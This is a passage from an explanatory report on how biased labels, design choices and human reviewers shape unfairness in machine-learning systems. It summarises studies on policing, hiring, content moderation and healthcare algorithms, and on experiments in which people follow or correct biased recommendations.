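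| Threshold for Black pedestrians | Searched | Found with contraband | Label: result of the search | Label: whether officers searched | Label: result, with "nothing" for anyone not searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no bias) | 100 | 50 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| 0% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 100% | 30% |

A model trained to predict the officers' decisions inherits their bias, just as a filter inherits its annotator's bias. The same happens if the model's builders assume that anyone the officers didn't search was carrying no contraband. But if the model learns only from the results of searches, it gives Black pedestrians lower risk scores the more biased the officers are against them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

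This happens because unbiased officers search only the most suspicious people. The model can't see suspicious behaviour, so it applies those people's 50% rate to everyone with the same record. Biased officers also search calmer people, which brings the estimate closer to the truth. If white pedestrians behaved in the same three ways, their score would stay at 50%. So if officers used a 20% threshold for Black pedestrians, the model would rate Black pedestrians as less risky than white pedestrians, even though the real risk is equal.

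Bias reversal can also occur when prejudice leads to fewer labels for a group. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires only unusually good ones. A model trained on employees' later performance then predicts better performance for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same CV, and recommends more Black applicants than it would if the manager had been fair. But many hiring models are trained on managers' hiring decisions instead, and these models reproduce the managers' prejudice.

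Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They simulated different levels of bias by treating some searches as if they hadn't happened, and they hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half of its predictions, while models trained on the other two labels placed more of them there. The results match the theory, but the bias was artificial, and all the data came from people whom real officers had chosen to search.

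Bias reversal requires officers to report what they find honestly, since fabricated evidence would bias the labels. The model must also use race or be able to infer it from other features. If it can infer race only imperfectly, the gap between the groups can move in either direction. When these conditions hold, training officers to search fairly would spare many innocent people a search but make the resulting model harsher on Black pedestrians, so the model's builders would have to correct for how officers chose whom to search.

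### When inconsistency is useful

Reducing noise can also have a cost. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, imagines a recruiter who chooses between two types of candidate for a job test. Type 1 candidates are more likely to pass, but the recruiter prefers type 0. The recruiter picks type 1 only when something irrelevant, such as the weather or a good mood, outweighs this preference. Let q be the probability of picking type 1, and p₁ and p₀ the pass rates of the two types. A model that counts untested candidates as failures learns these scores:

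type 1: q × p₁

type 0: (1 − q) × p₀

The model then always picks the type with the higher score. It treats missing results in the same way that made the police model inherit bias, and its scores also underrate the group that the bias harms. But the model only needs to rank the two types correctly, and it may be enough for the recruiter to pick type 1 fairly often. In the table, 60% of type 1 candidates and 30% of type 0 candidates would pass.

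| How often the recruiter picks type 1 | Score for type 1 | Score for type 0 | Pass rate of the recruiter's picks | Pass rate of the model's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 42% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 36% | 30% |
| Never | 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |

In this example, the model overcomes the bias if the recruiter picks type 1 more than a third of the time. A training course that made the recruiter more consistent without changing the preference for type 0 could move the company from the first row to the second, where the model would be worse than the recruiter it replaced. Cowgill suggests that experts may likewise be poor sources of training data, because some research finds them more consistent than other people but also more biased.

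This argument is theoretical, and it assumes that the inconsistency is unrelated to candidates' ability and that the test results are fair. If the people who mark the test gave type 1's passes less than half their proper value, no amount of inconsistency would remove the bias from the model in the example.

The argument applies only when a decision reveals an outcome. A recruiter who tests a candidate on a whim learns whether that person can pass. Labelling a post on a whim doesn't reveal whether it is abusive, so there is still good reason to want consistent annotators. Companies also don't need inconsistent recruiters, since they could choose a few candidates at random to test. Cowgill notes that such planned experiments use randomness much more efficiently.

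### More data and more features

When a model performs badly for one group, developers often collect more data on that group. Li and colleagues tested five strategies for choosing which examples to label next, three of which aim to reduce unfairness. They began with US census data that record whether a person earned more than $50,000. About a third of the men and a tenth of the women did. They treated income as a biased proxy for something like skill, and created "true" labels by changing some women's labels from low to high until the same share of women and men had high labels. The models started with 10 labelled people and learned from up to 200 more.

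As one of the fairness strategies added data, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank when the team measured it with the recorded labels, but grew when they used the true labels. A model that predicts a low income for everyone illustrates how this can happen. According to the recorded labels, it is correct for 90% of the women and 67% of the men, so men seem to need help. According to the true labels, it is correct for only 67% of the women too, so a strategy that concentrates on men would neglect women.

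The results were similar for 1,471 tweets that about ten crowdworkers each labelled for offensive language. To create a worst case, Li and colleagues trained models on the label from each tweet's most biased annotator. The strategy that looked fairest by those labels was the least fair by the original ones. However, the original labels came from the smaller of the two Twitter collections in which Sap, Card and colleagues found dialect bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels they treated as true may also be biased, in which case they underestimated the problem.

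Adding features can do similar damage. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that a feature can improve predictions of a proxy label while making predictions of the real outcome worse. Their main example uses a person's neighbourhood to predict arrests, a proxy for crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 residents, 50 of whom commit a crime every year. Police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a tenth in the second. The table describes the residents whom police did not arrest last year.

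| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents not arrested last year | 75 | 95 |
| Of these, will offend this year | 25 (33%) | 45 (47%) |
| Chance of arrest this year | 17% | 5% |

A clean record is stronger evidence that someone has not offended in the heavily policed neighbourhood, because an offender there would probably have been caught. Yet a model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input rates people with clean records there as more than three times as risky as those in the other neighbourhood. Without that input, it would give everyone with a clean record the same score, which is less wrong.

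Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for such cases. Developers should leave out a feature if it is linked to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions among people who are alike in all other recorded respects. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the feature. If the labels contain only random errors, extra information generally helps.

The rule is hard to apply because the true outcome is usually unrecorded. The team used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county to compare models with and without information on whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. They had to simulate who would reoffend, and the choice between the models depended on how strongly they assumed location affects crime.

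### Correcting the algorithm or the labels

Developers can also leave biased labels as they are and try to stop the model from learning the bias. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared this approach with changing the labels. They used 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two Twitter collections. One method first trained a simple model given only each tweet's dialect, then trained the main model alongside it to reduce the main model's reliance on dialect. Another trained the model on only the third of the tweets that were hardest for it to classify.

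The team used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If annotators had called a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the team relabelled the tweet as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in the dialect. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%.

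| Training method | Harmless tweets in African American English flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 points |
| Reduced reliance on dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 points |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 points |
| Changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 points |

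The figures for authors come from a separate set of tweets by people who had stated their race. Changing the labels reduced the gap between authors by about a third, more than any automatic method did. Training on a random third of the tweets left a gap of 5.0 points, and the method that targeted dialect did no better.

Two-thirds of the gap remained after the team changed the labels. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences between the tweets, since nobody had labelled them for toxicity. The correction was also crude. One of the classifiers used to assess the rewritten tweets had been trained on the biased labels, and the team warned against using GPT-3's translations in practice. The models are old, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison between methods.

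In experiments on images, automatic methods also did poorly when the labels were biased. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) reports tests on face photographs with deliberately biased labels. When the amount of bias rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 84.8% to 77.0%, and the difference between groups' selection rates grew from 6.2 to 25.2 percentage points. Four existing alternatives to ordinary training left that difference at 22.5 to 25.4 points.

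### Tests that share the bias

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, changing the labels lowered the model's F1 score on the test tweets from 92.3 to 91.6. The lower score may not mean the model got worse, because the test labels came from the same annotators as the original training labels. A model could therefore score higher by repeating those annotators' mistakes.

The earlier example of 1,000 posts shows how a fairer filter can lose such a test. The filter trained on the annotators' labels removed group B's borderline and hostile posts, while a filter trained on perfect labels would remove only the hostile ones. Here is how the two filters perform on group B's 500 posts:

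| | Trained on the annotators' labels | Trained on perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by the annotators' labels | 67% | 63% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 86% |
| True false positive rate | 25% | 2.5% |

A developer who tested both filters on the annotators' labels would keep the worse one, and might conclude that fairness reduces accuracy. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) argue in *Unlocking Fairness* that researchers often make this mistake by designing methods for biased labels and then evaluating them on biased labels. The team added increasing amounts of bias to data whose fair labels they knew, and scored the models against the fair labels. In these tests, making a model fairer often made it more accurate too.

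This is the best case for improving labels, because fairness and accuracy rise together when the labels were the problem. It is weaker evidence about real systems. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference pointed out that all the experiments used synthetic data, and that the proposed method learns partly from unlabelled examples it assumes are fair. According to *How to be fair?*, Wick and colleagues also acknowledged that all the other fairness methods they tested failed when the sample was skewed.

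Cowgill's model also suggests that companies that only build algorithms where the fit is good will tend to avoid the cases in which an algorithm could reduce bias most. The predictions of an algorithm that corrects a recruiter's prejudice must often differ from the historical data, so it fits the data less well than an algorithm that copies the recruiter.

### Measuring bias with few true answers

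A fair test needs some answers that people trust more than the ordinary labels, and these are expensive to get. A company might ask a panel of senior recruiters to study a few hundred applications without time pressure, but not the thousands that its staff have already decided on. Comparing each recruiter's selection rates for men and women is cheaper, but the rates can differ for reasons other than prejudice. A prejudiced recruiter can also produce equal rates, for example by choosing weak candidates from a minority group to meet a quota.

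Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, make use of the tendency of models to copy the people they learn from. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a separate model to imitate each recruiter's past decisions.
2. Adjust each model's cut-offs for men and women, so that the number of people it accepts stands in the same ratio to the number the recruiter accepted in both groups. This is meant to keep errors from the training process out of the estimate of the recruiter's bias.
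3. Run the models on the applications that the panel judged, which the recruiters need never have seen.
4. Compare each model's decisions with the panel's.

For instance, if one recruiter's model accepts 45 of 50 qualified men and 30 of 50 qualified women, the estimated bias is 30 percentage points.

The team tested the method on four public datasets about incomes, credit, promotions and hospital readmissions. They simulated ten decision-makers who held women to a higher standard, recognising about 95% of the qualified men but between 54% and 90% of the qualified women. With 100 to 400 true answers per group, the method estimated the bias more accurately than three alternatives in every setting but one, where one alternative did about as well. Its error was often less than half that of the obvious approach, which is to train a model on the true answers and compare the model's predictions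 with people's decisions.

These decision-makers were simulated, and real ones may be harder to imitate, especially if they rely on information missing from the data. The estimate is also only as fair as the panel, so if senior recruiters share their juniors' prejudice, the juniors will appear to have none.

Even an accurate estimate doesn't explain why someone is biased. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) studied people who approve small loans, and used a mathematical model of their decisions to separate two kinds of gender bias. Preference-based bias is a taste for lending to one group, and belief-based bias comes from expectations about who will repay. Evidence about repayment can correct a mistaken belief, but it gives someone with a preference no reason to change it.

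## How much bias comes from the designers' decisions?

The people who design a model make choices that affect every case, while a loan officer or an annotator judges one case at a time. Designers decide what the model predicts, which categories annotators can choose from, what the instructions say, which inputs the model gets and how high a score must be to trigger an action. A bad choice can make a model unfair even if every record is accurate and every annotator is careful. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have changed what a model predicts and measured the effect.

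### Predicting cost instead of illness

US hospitals and insurers often run programmes that give very ill patients extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so an algorithm scores patients to find those who most need a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind, using one large hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

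The algorithm's label was a patient's total medical costs for the year, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The algorithm did not use race, which shows that leaving race out does not prevent bias caused by a bad label.

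This happened because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including difficulty getting to a doctor, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own prejudice. Checking the cost records more carefully would not have helped, because the records were correct.

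The team then trained three new models on the same hospital's records, again excluding race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients' share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
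| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Black patients made up about 12% of the records, and predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled their share of the top group. The model that predicted illness was worse at finding expensive patients, which would matter to an insurer that wanted only to control spending. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, so predicting illness or avoidable cost suits their purpose better.

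The study's abstract gives a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which came from a simulation rather than from changing the label. The team replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation measures the size of the disparity. A model that has to predict illness, and has no data on patients' race, could not make the same swaps.

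The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the sample, inputs and training process unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This measure may have missed some bias, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor can have undiagnosed conditions.

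*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) attributes the original mistake partly to gaps in people's knowledge. Data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would distort a cost label, and ethics teams may not have known how to check for it. Training might fill those gaps, but predicting cost was also the industry convention. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. A better-informed engineer would probably have had to persuade an employer to accept a worse score on that measure.

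### Learning from patients instead of doctors

Two of the same researchers later worked on a study of knee osteoarthritis that changed whose judgement a model learned from. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain could come from causes outside the knee, such as stress. Or the standard grading system, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, could miss damage inside the knee.

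To find out, the team trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays alone. They used 25,049 images of 2,877 patients for training and tested the network on 1,295 other patients. The table shows how much of the difference in pain between groups each measure of severity explains. Pain is scored on a 100-point scale.

| Groups compared | Difference in pain | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the model's scores |
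|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients and others | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

Stress can raise the pain a patient reports, but it doesn't show on an X-ray, so the model could learn only about pain with visible signs. It might still have detected a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain for Black patients. The team found that the scores predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, which is evidence against this. Neither measure predicted an individual's pain well, with the model's scores accounting for 16% of the variation and the grades for 10%. The team also could not determine which features of the knee the model used.

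The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. A model trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. Models trained on equally large but diverse samples explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grades.

Patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. Of the Black patients' knees, 11% had both severe pain and a severe grade, which would make them candidates for surgery. This rose to 22% when the team used the model's scores instead of the grades. These figures are estimates of who might qualify, and the study did not test whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

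### Categories and instructions

When annotators label data specifically for a model, its designers choose which labels they can use, and that choice can affect bias even if the annotators stay the same. For example, in the smaller Twitter collection that Sap, Card and colleagues examined, the label "offensive" was linked to African American English, but "hate speech" was not. A filter trained to remove only hate speech would probably have picked up less of the annotators' bias against the dialect, but it would also have left up more offensive posts.

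Annotators rarely have a say in these categories. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers. They found that clients turned their own needs into categories and instructions, managers passed these down, and staff treated them as technical facts instead of choices. Miceli and colleagues argue that research on biased labels has therefore focused too much on annotators' personal views. They recommend that projects record who decided what, so that others can question those decisions. They chose companies with clear hierarchies, where they expected to see this pressure, and they did not measure its effect on any model.

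In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured how instructions affect what crowdworkers write, though not about social groups. They studied 14 datasets for testing language models, most of them made up of questions that crowdworkers had written after reading a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 61% of what the crowdworkers wrote repeated it. In one dataset, every example about the length of an event used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the resulting questions. When the instructions for two of the datasets contained no examples, the usual pattern became much less common.

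The researchers then trained models on only the questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models scored 55.9 on new questions that followed it and 42.2 on questions that didn't. The larger models scored 54.5 and 50.0, and training on all the questions narrowed both gaps. Adding examples to the instructions doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since in some of the datasets with the most examples, crowdworkers repeated the pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each crowdworker a different random selection of examples.

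The same thing could plausibly happen with dialect. If most of the abusive posts quoted in a platform's guidelines were in African American English, annotators might learn to treat the dialect as a sign of abuse. Retraining the annotators to follow the guidelines more closely would then make the labels worse.

### Trusting experts where they agree

Sometimes the records contain no good target. When someone reports possible child abuse to a US hotline, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to the home. Some agencies give call workers a risk score that predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child from the family. But a child can be in danger without needing to leave home, so removal is too narrow a target. Call workers' past decisions reflect a broader idea of risk, but they contain mistakes.

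De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from the workers only where they would agree with one another. Each call usually has just one worker's decision, so the method has to estimate agreement indirectly:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions.
2. Select the calls on which it predicts one decision with high confidence, such as 95%.
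3. Discard any of these for which the confidence depends on only one or a few workers.
4. Train the final model on the workers' decisions for the calls that remain, and on the recorded outcomes for all other calls.

Suppose workers investigated 98 of 100 calls that described the same combination of problems, and the authorities removed 10 of the children. A model trained on removals scores such calls at 10%. The combined model scores them close to 98% if many different workers made the decisions.

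The third step is necessary because workers don't handle a random mix of calls. One person may take most of the night calls and always treat them in the same way, which would look like agreement. The method therefore estimates how much a prediction would change if each worker's past decisions counted slightly more. It sorts these influences from largest (s₁) to smallest and calculates, among other measures,

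centre of mass = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + 3 × s₃ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …)

The result is 2.5 when four workers have equal influence and 1 when one worker has all of it. A low value is therefore a sign that the apparent agreement is one person's habit.

In tests on hotline data, the method significantly improved precision for high-risk cases that the removal label missed. It could also make bias worse, because experts can agree for bad reasons. If all the workers investigated families from one ethnic group on weak evidence, the method would treat their decisions as reliable labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend comparing how often the experts' consistent decisions go against each group, but acknowledge that this can't establish whether the decisions are fair.

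### Inputs and cut-offs

An input can distort a model's predictions in the same way as a bad label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) describes a model that used colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries to predict strokes. None of these has much to do with strokes, but they all indicate that a patient sees doctors often. Such a model may work worse for people who get less medical care, even if it is trained to predict the right outcome.

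The cut-off matters too, and changing it costs nothing. In the earlier example of 1,000 posts, biased annotators led the filter to give borderline posts a score of 0.42 in group A and 0.56 in group B, and hostile posts 0.74 and 0.82. Here is what the filter does at different cut-offs:

| Cut-off | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Abusive posts left up, group A | Abusive posts left up, group B |
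|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25% | 25% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 25% | 60 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 2.5% | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The labels are equally biased in every row, yet at 0.4 and 0.6 the filter treats the groups identically. The bias has an effect only if the cut-off falls between the two groups' scores for the same kind of post. Real posts vary continuously, so the bias would affect some of them at any cut-off, but a designer could still look for a cut-off where it affects few. To do this, the designer needs some labels they trust.

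### Can engineers do better?

If designers' decisions cause bias, reminding or training the designers might reduce it. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this with about 400 machine learning engineers, most of whom were taking an intensive university course. Each engineer built a model to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of facts found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The new people had all taken the test, so the researchers could check about 8.2 million predictions against real scores. They also changed the gender on some applications to see whether the prediction changed.

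The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- One group received training data from a representative sample of people.
- A second received a skewed sample. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), who registered the experiment in advance, describe it as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths.
- A third received the skewed sample and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
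- A fourth received the skewed sample, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for skewed samples.

Within each group, the engineers also had different incentives to be accurate. For the students, the score needed to pass the assignment and the extra credit for doing better both varied.

Most of the bias came from the skewed data. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from engineers who received it working longer and responding more to incentives. The reminder made models more accurate, but mainly by reducing the variance of their errors rather than the bias. The guide reduced bias when engineers understood it, but most did not follow it, and the engineers given the guide built worse models as a group than those given only the reminder. The registration had included the possibility that engineers might ignore or misapply the new techniques.

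Choosing different engineers did not help either. Women, members of minorities and engineers who showed little implicit gender bias in a psychological test did not write less biased code. With only about 20 Black or Latino engineers, though, the experiment could say little about them in particular. Mixed teams had a different advantage. Two men's models tended to make the same errors, whereas a man's and a woman's errors were less closely related. If two models' errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

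σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two models therefore reduces the variance by 5% if ρ is 0.9 and by 35% if it is 0.3. Like averaging annotators, this does not reduce an error that both models share.

Designers may matter more than this experiment suggests, because it did not test all of their decisions. The researchers had already chosen the target, an objective test score, so the engineers could not make the mistake that the health algorithm's designers made. In a company, somebody also decides which data to collect, and that decision would count as "data" in this experiment. The results do suggest that a general warning about bias is a weak remedy, and that technical advice needs to come with enough support for people to use it.

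Engineers may also fail to notice mistakes that produce the results they expect. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave a programming task to applicants for research jobs at an international organisation. They randomised whether a simple coding error led to a plausible or a surprising result. Applicants were 20% more likely to find the error if the result was surprising. The study did not involve machine learning, but the same tendency could affect it. Suppose engineers catch 50 of every 100 errors that make a model's results fit a stereotype and 60 of every 100 that make them contradict it. The remaining errors would favour the stereotype by 50 to 40, even if the engineers had no wish to discriminate.

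### How the effects compare

The workshop paper by Cowgill and colleagues gives the direction of most effects but not their size. Some of the other studies allow a rough comparison of changing the target with improving the labels or the way people choose.

| What changed | Measure of bias | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: health and cost instead of cost alone | Black patients' excess chronic conditions at the same score | 48,772 | 7,758 | 84% |
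| Target: patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades | Racial gap in pain that severity does not explain | 9.7 points | 6.1 points | 37% |
| Labels: corrections to tweets in African American English | Gap between Black and white authors in tweets flagged | 5.4 points | 3.7 points | 31% |
| Choices: more time to pick films, two experiments | Places by which the model favoured own-group films | 2.7 and 3.3 | 1.0 and 1.9 | 63% and 42% |

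The largest reduction in bias came from a new target, but the comparison favours the two models given new targets. The new health label was partly a prediction of illness, and researchers measured its success by counting illnesses. The knee model learned to predict pain, and researchers judged it by how well it explained pain. The model trained on corrected tweets had a harder test, on a separate set of tweets. The health algorithm's fault was also unusually easy to fix, because the hospital's records already contained a better target. A filter that learns to detect abuse may have no better target, in which case its designers would have to improve the labels.

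The health study also allows a direct comparison with human review, because doctors made the final decision on many patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%. These simulations leave out practical matters that affect who can join, but they suggest the doctors corrected only a small part of a bias that a different label would have largely avoided.

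## Do reviewers correct biased recommendations in experiments?

The doctors who made the final choice for the health programme barely changed who got in. Hospital records can't show whether the doctors trusted the scores, overlooked the bias or had good reasons to agree. Experiments can better separate these explanations, because researchers decide what advice people get and can give some people none.

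One measure makes the experiments easier to compare. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, calculate how far advice moves people as

influence = (judgement with advice − judgement without advice) / (advice − judgement without advice)

Suppose people put a defendant's risk at 30% when they judge alone and at 42% when they see a computer's estimate of 50%. They have moved 12 of the 20 percentage points towards the computer's estimate, so its influence is 0.6. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, pushes influence towards 1. Influence moves towards 0 when people show algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results.

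If advice has the same influence whoever it concerns, the gap between groups in the final decisions is a weighted average:

final gap = influence × system's gap + (1 − influence) × reviewers' own gap

If a system rates one group 10 points too risky and the reviewers would treat both groups alike, an influence of 0.6 leaves a gap of 6 points. If the system is even-handed but the reviewers have a 10-point prejudice, the same influence produces a gap of 4 points. Reviewers who follow all advice equally can therefore reduce a system's bias, but they can also add their own bias to a fair system. To do better, they would have to follow biased advice less than fair advice.

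### Advice that came with a warning

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission that tested whether reviewers correct biased recommendations. The participants were 1,411 people who work in hiring or banking in Germany and Italy. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of a loan's proceeds to return to the lender. Hiring professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had solved more sums, and bankers received what the borrowers they chose had paid back.

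About a third of the professionals had no advice. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system, which used the applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system, which also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

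The professionals gave equal weight to the two systems' grades. Without advice, they tended to choose women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic system turned the preference for women into one for men, and made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

Yet participants did not follow either system closely. When a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, whichever system they had. This comparison probably makes the systems look better than they would in real hiring, because the researchers had trained them on the same applicants, while an employer's system has to judge applicants whose results were not in its training data.

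Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the result as algorithm aversion. They also conclude that people overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic one more when its advice matched those preferences. Their data support the claim about the fair system better than the claim about the generic one. The preferences participants stated before choosing did predict their choices, but just as strongly without advice as with either system. The generic system did not widen the gap between the choices of participants who preferred men and those who preferred women, as it should have if people had accepted its bias towards men mainly when they shared it.

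The result matters for policy because the European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, concludes that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### Choosing between equally good candidates

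Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much stronger deference. They asked 528 people in the US to screen CVs for up to four jobs each. Five men had applied for each job. Four had CVs of similar quality, with names and club memberships that signalled their race. Two of these four were white and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth man was clearly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to choose three of the five. The team discarded any shortlist that included the unqualified man, so each remaining shortlist had two men from one group and one from the other.

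The recommendations were simulated. In the "moderate" condition, they favoured either white candidates or the other group, about as often as three real language models had favoured white candidates in a separate test. In the "severe" condition, they favoured one group every time. The table gives estimates for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager, based on all 1,526 scenarios, which also covered low-paid jobs.

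| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Shortlists with two white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Without advice, people were even-handed. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced the bias almost exactly, in either direction. For low-paid jobs, they followed severely biased advice slightly less closely. Two white candidates made up 85% of shortlists when the advice favoured white candidates and 14% when it was biased against them.

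The 90% is a share of shortlists, and a man the system passed over could still take the third place. If 90% of shortlists contain two white men and one other candidate, each white candidate has a 95% chance of being shortlisted and each of the others has a 55% chance. That disparity is still large, and the recommendations created all of it, since everyone's chance was about 75% without advice.

Judging the recommendations to be poor or unimportant gave people limited protection against their bias. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for the well-paid jobs when the system recommended only non-white candidates. Among those who said the recommendations had not been important to them, choices barely changed when the bias fitted racial stereotypes about status, but shifted by 49 points on average when it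 contradicted them. These comparisons were exploratory, and people without advice chose evenly between white and non-white candidates, so a reluctance to look prejudiced may explain part of the pattern.

The design made it easy to follow the advice. The four candidates were about equally good and participants could not pick them all, so a recommendation was a convenient tie-breaker. Participants earned the same amount whomever they chose. Each person also saw at most one set of moderately biased recommendations, which is not enough to reveal a pattern, whereas a real recruiter might see hundreds.

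People did resist biased recommendations in a German experiment that let them treat equal candidates equally. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) showed 260 people, most with no experience in human resources, eight applicants for each of two jobs. Each applicant had a photo, a short career history and a score that supposedly came from an algorithm. For half the participants, the scores matched the applicants' qualifications. For the other half, applicants with Turkish names scored about 10 points lower than equally qualified Germans. Participants could change any score with a slider.

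Participants changed the biased scores more than the unbiased ones. On average, they lowered the German applicants' scores and raised the Turkish applicants' scores, which worked against the bias. But the difference between the two conditions was small, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in how much participants changed the scores, and some participants made the bias worse.

When the researchers asked directly, only 54 of the 130 people who saw biased scores (42%) said that the algorithm had favoured Germans. So did 15 of the 130 who saw unbiased scores, which suggests that some of the correct answers were guesses. People who had changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias. Many of them may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing that the errors all hurt the same group. Those corrections help the applicants being reviewed, but a reviewer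 who hasn't noticed a pattern can't report it to whoever maintains the system.

### A wrong mark with the right answer in view

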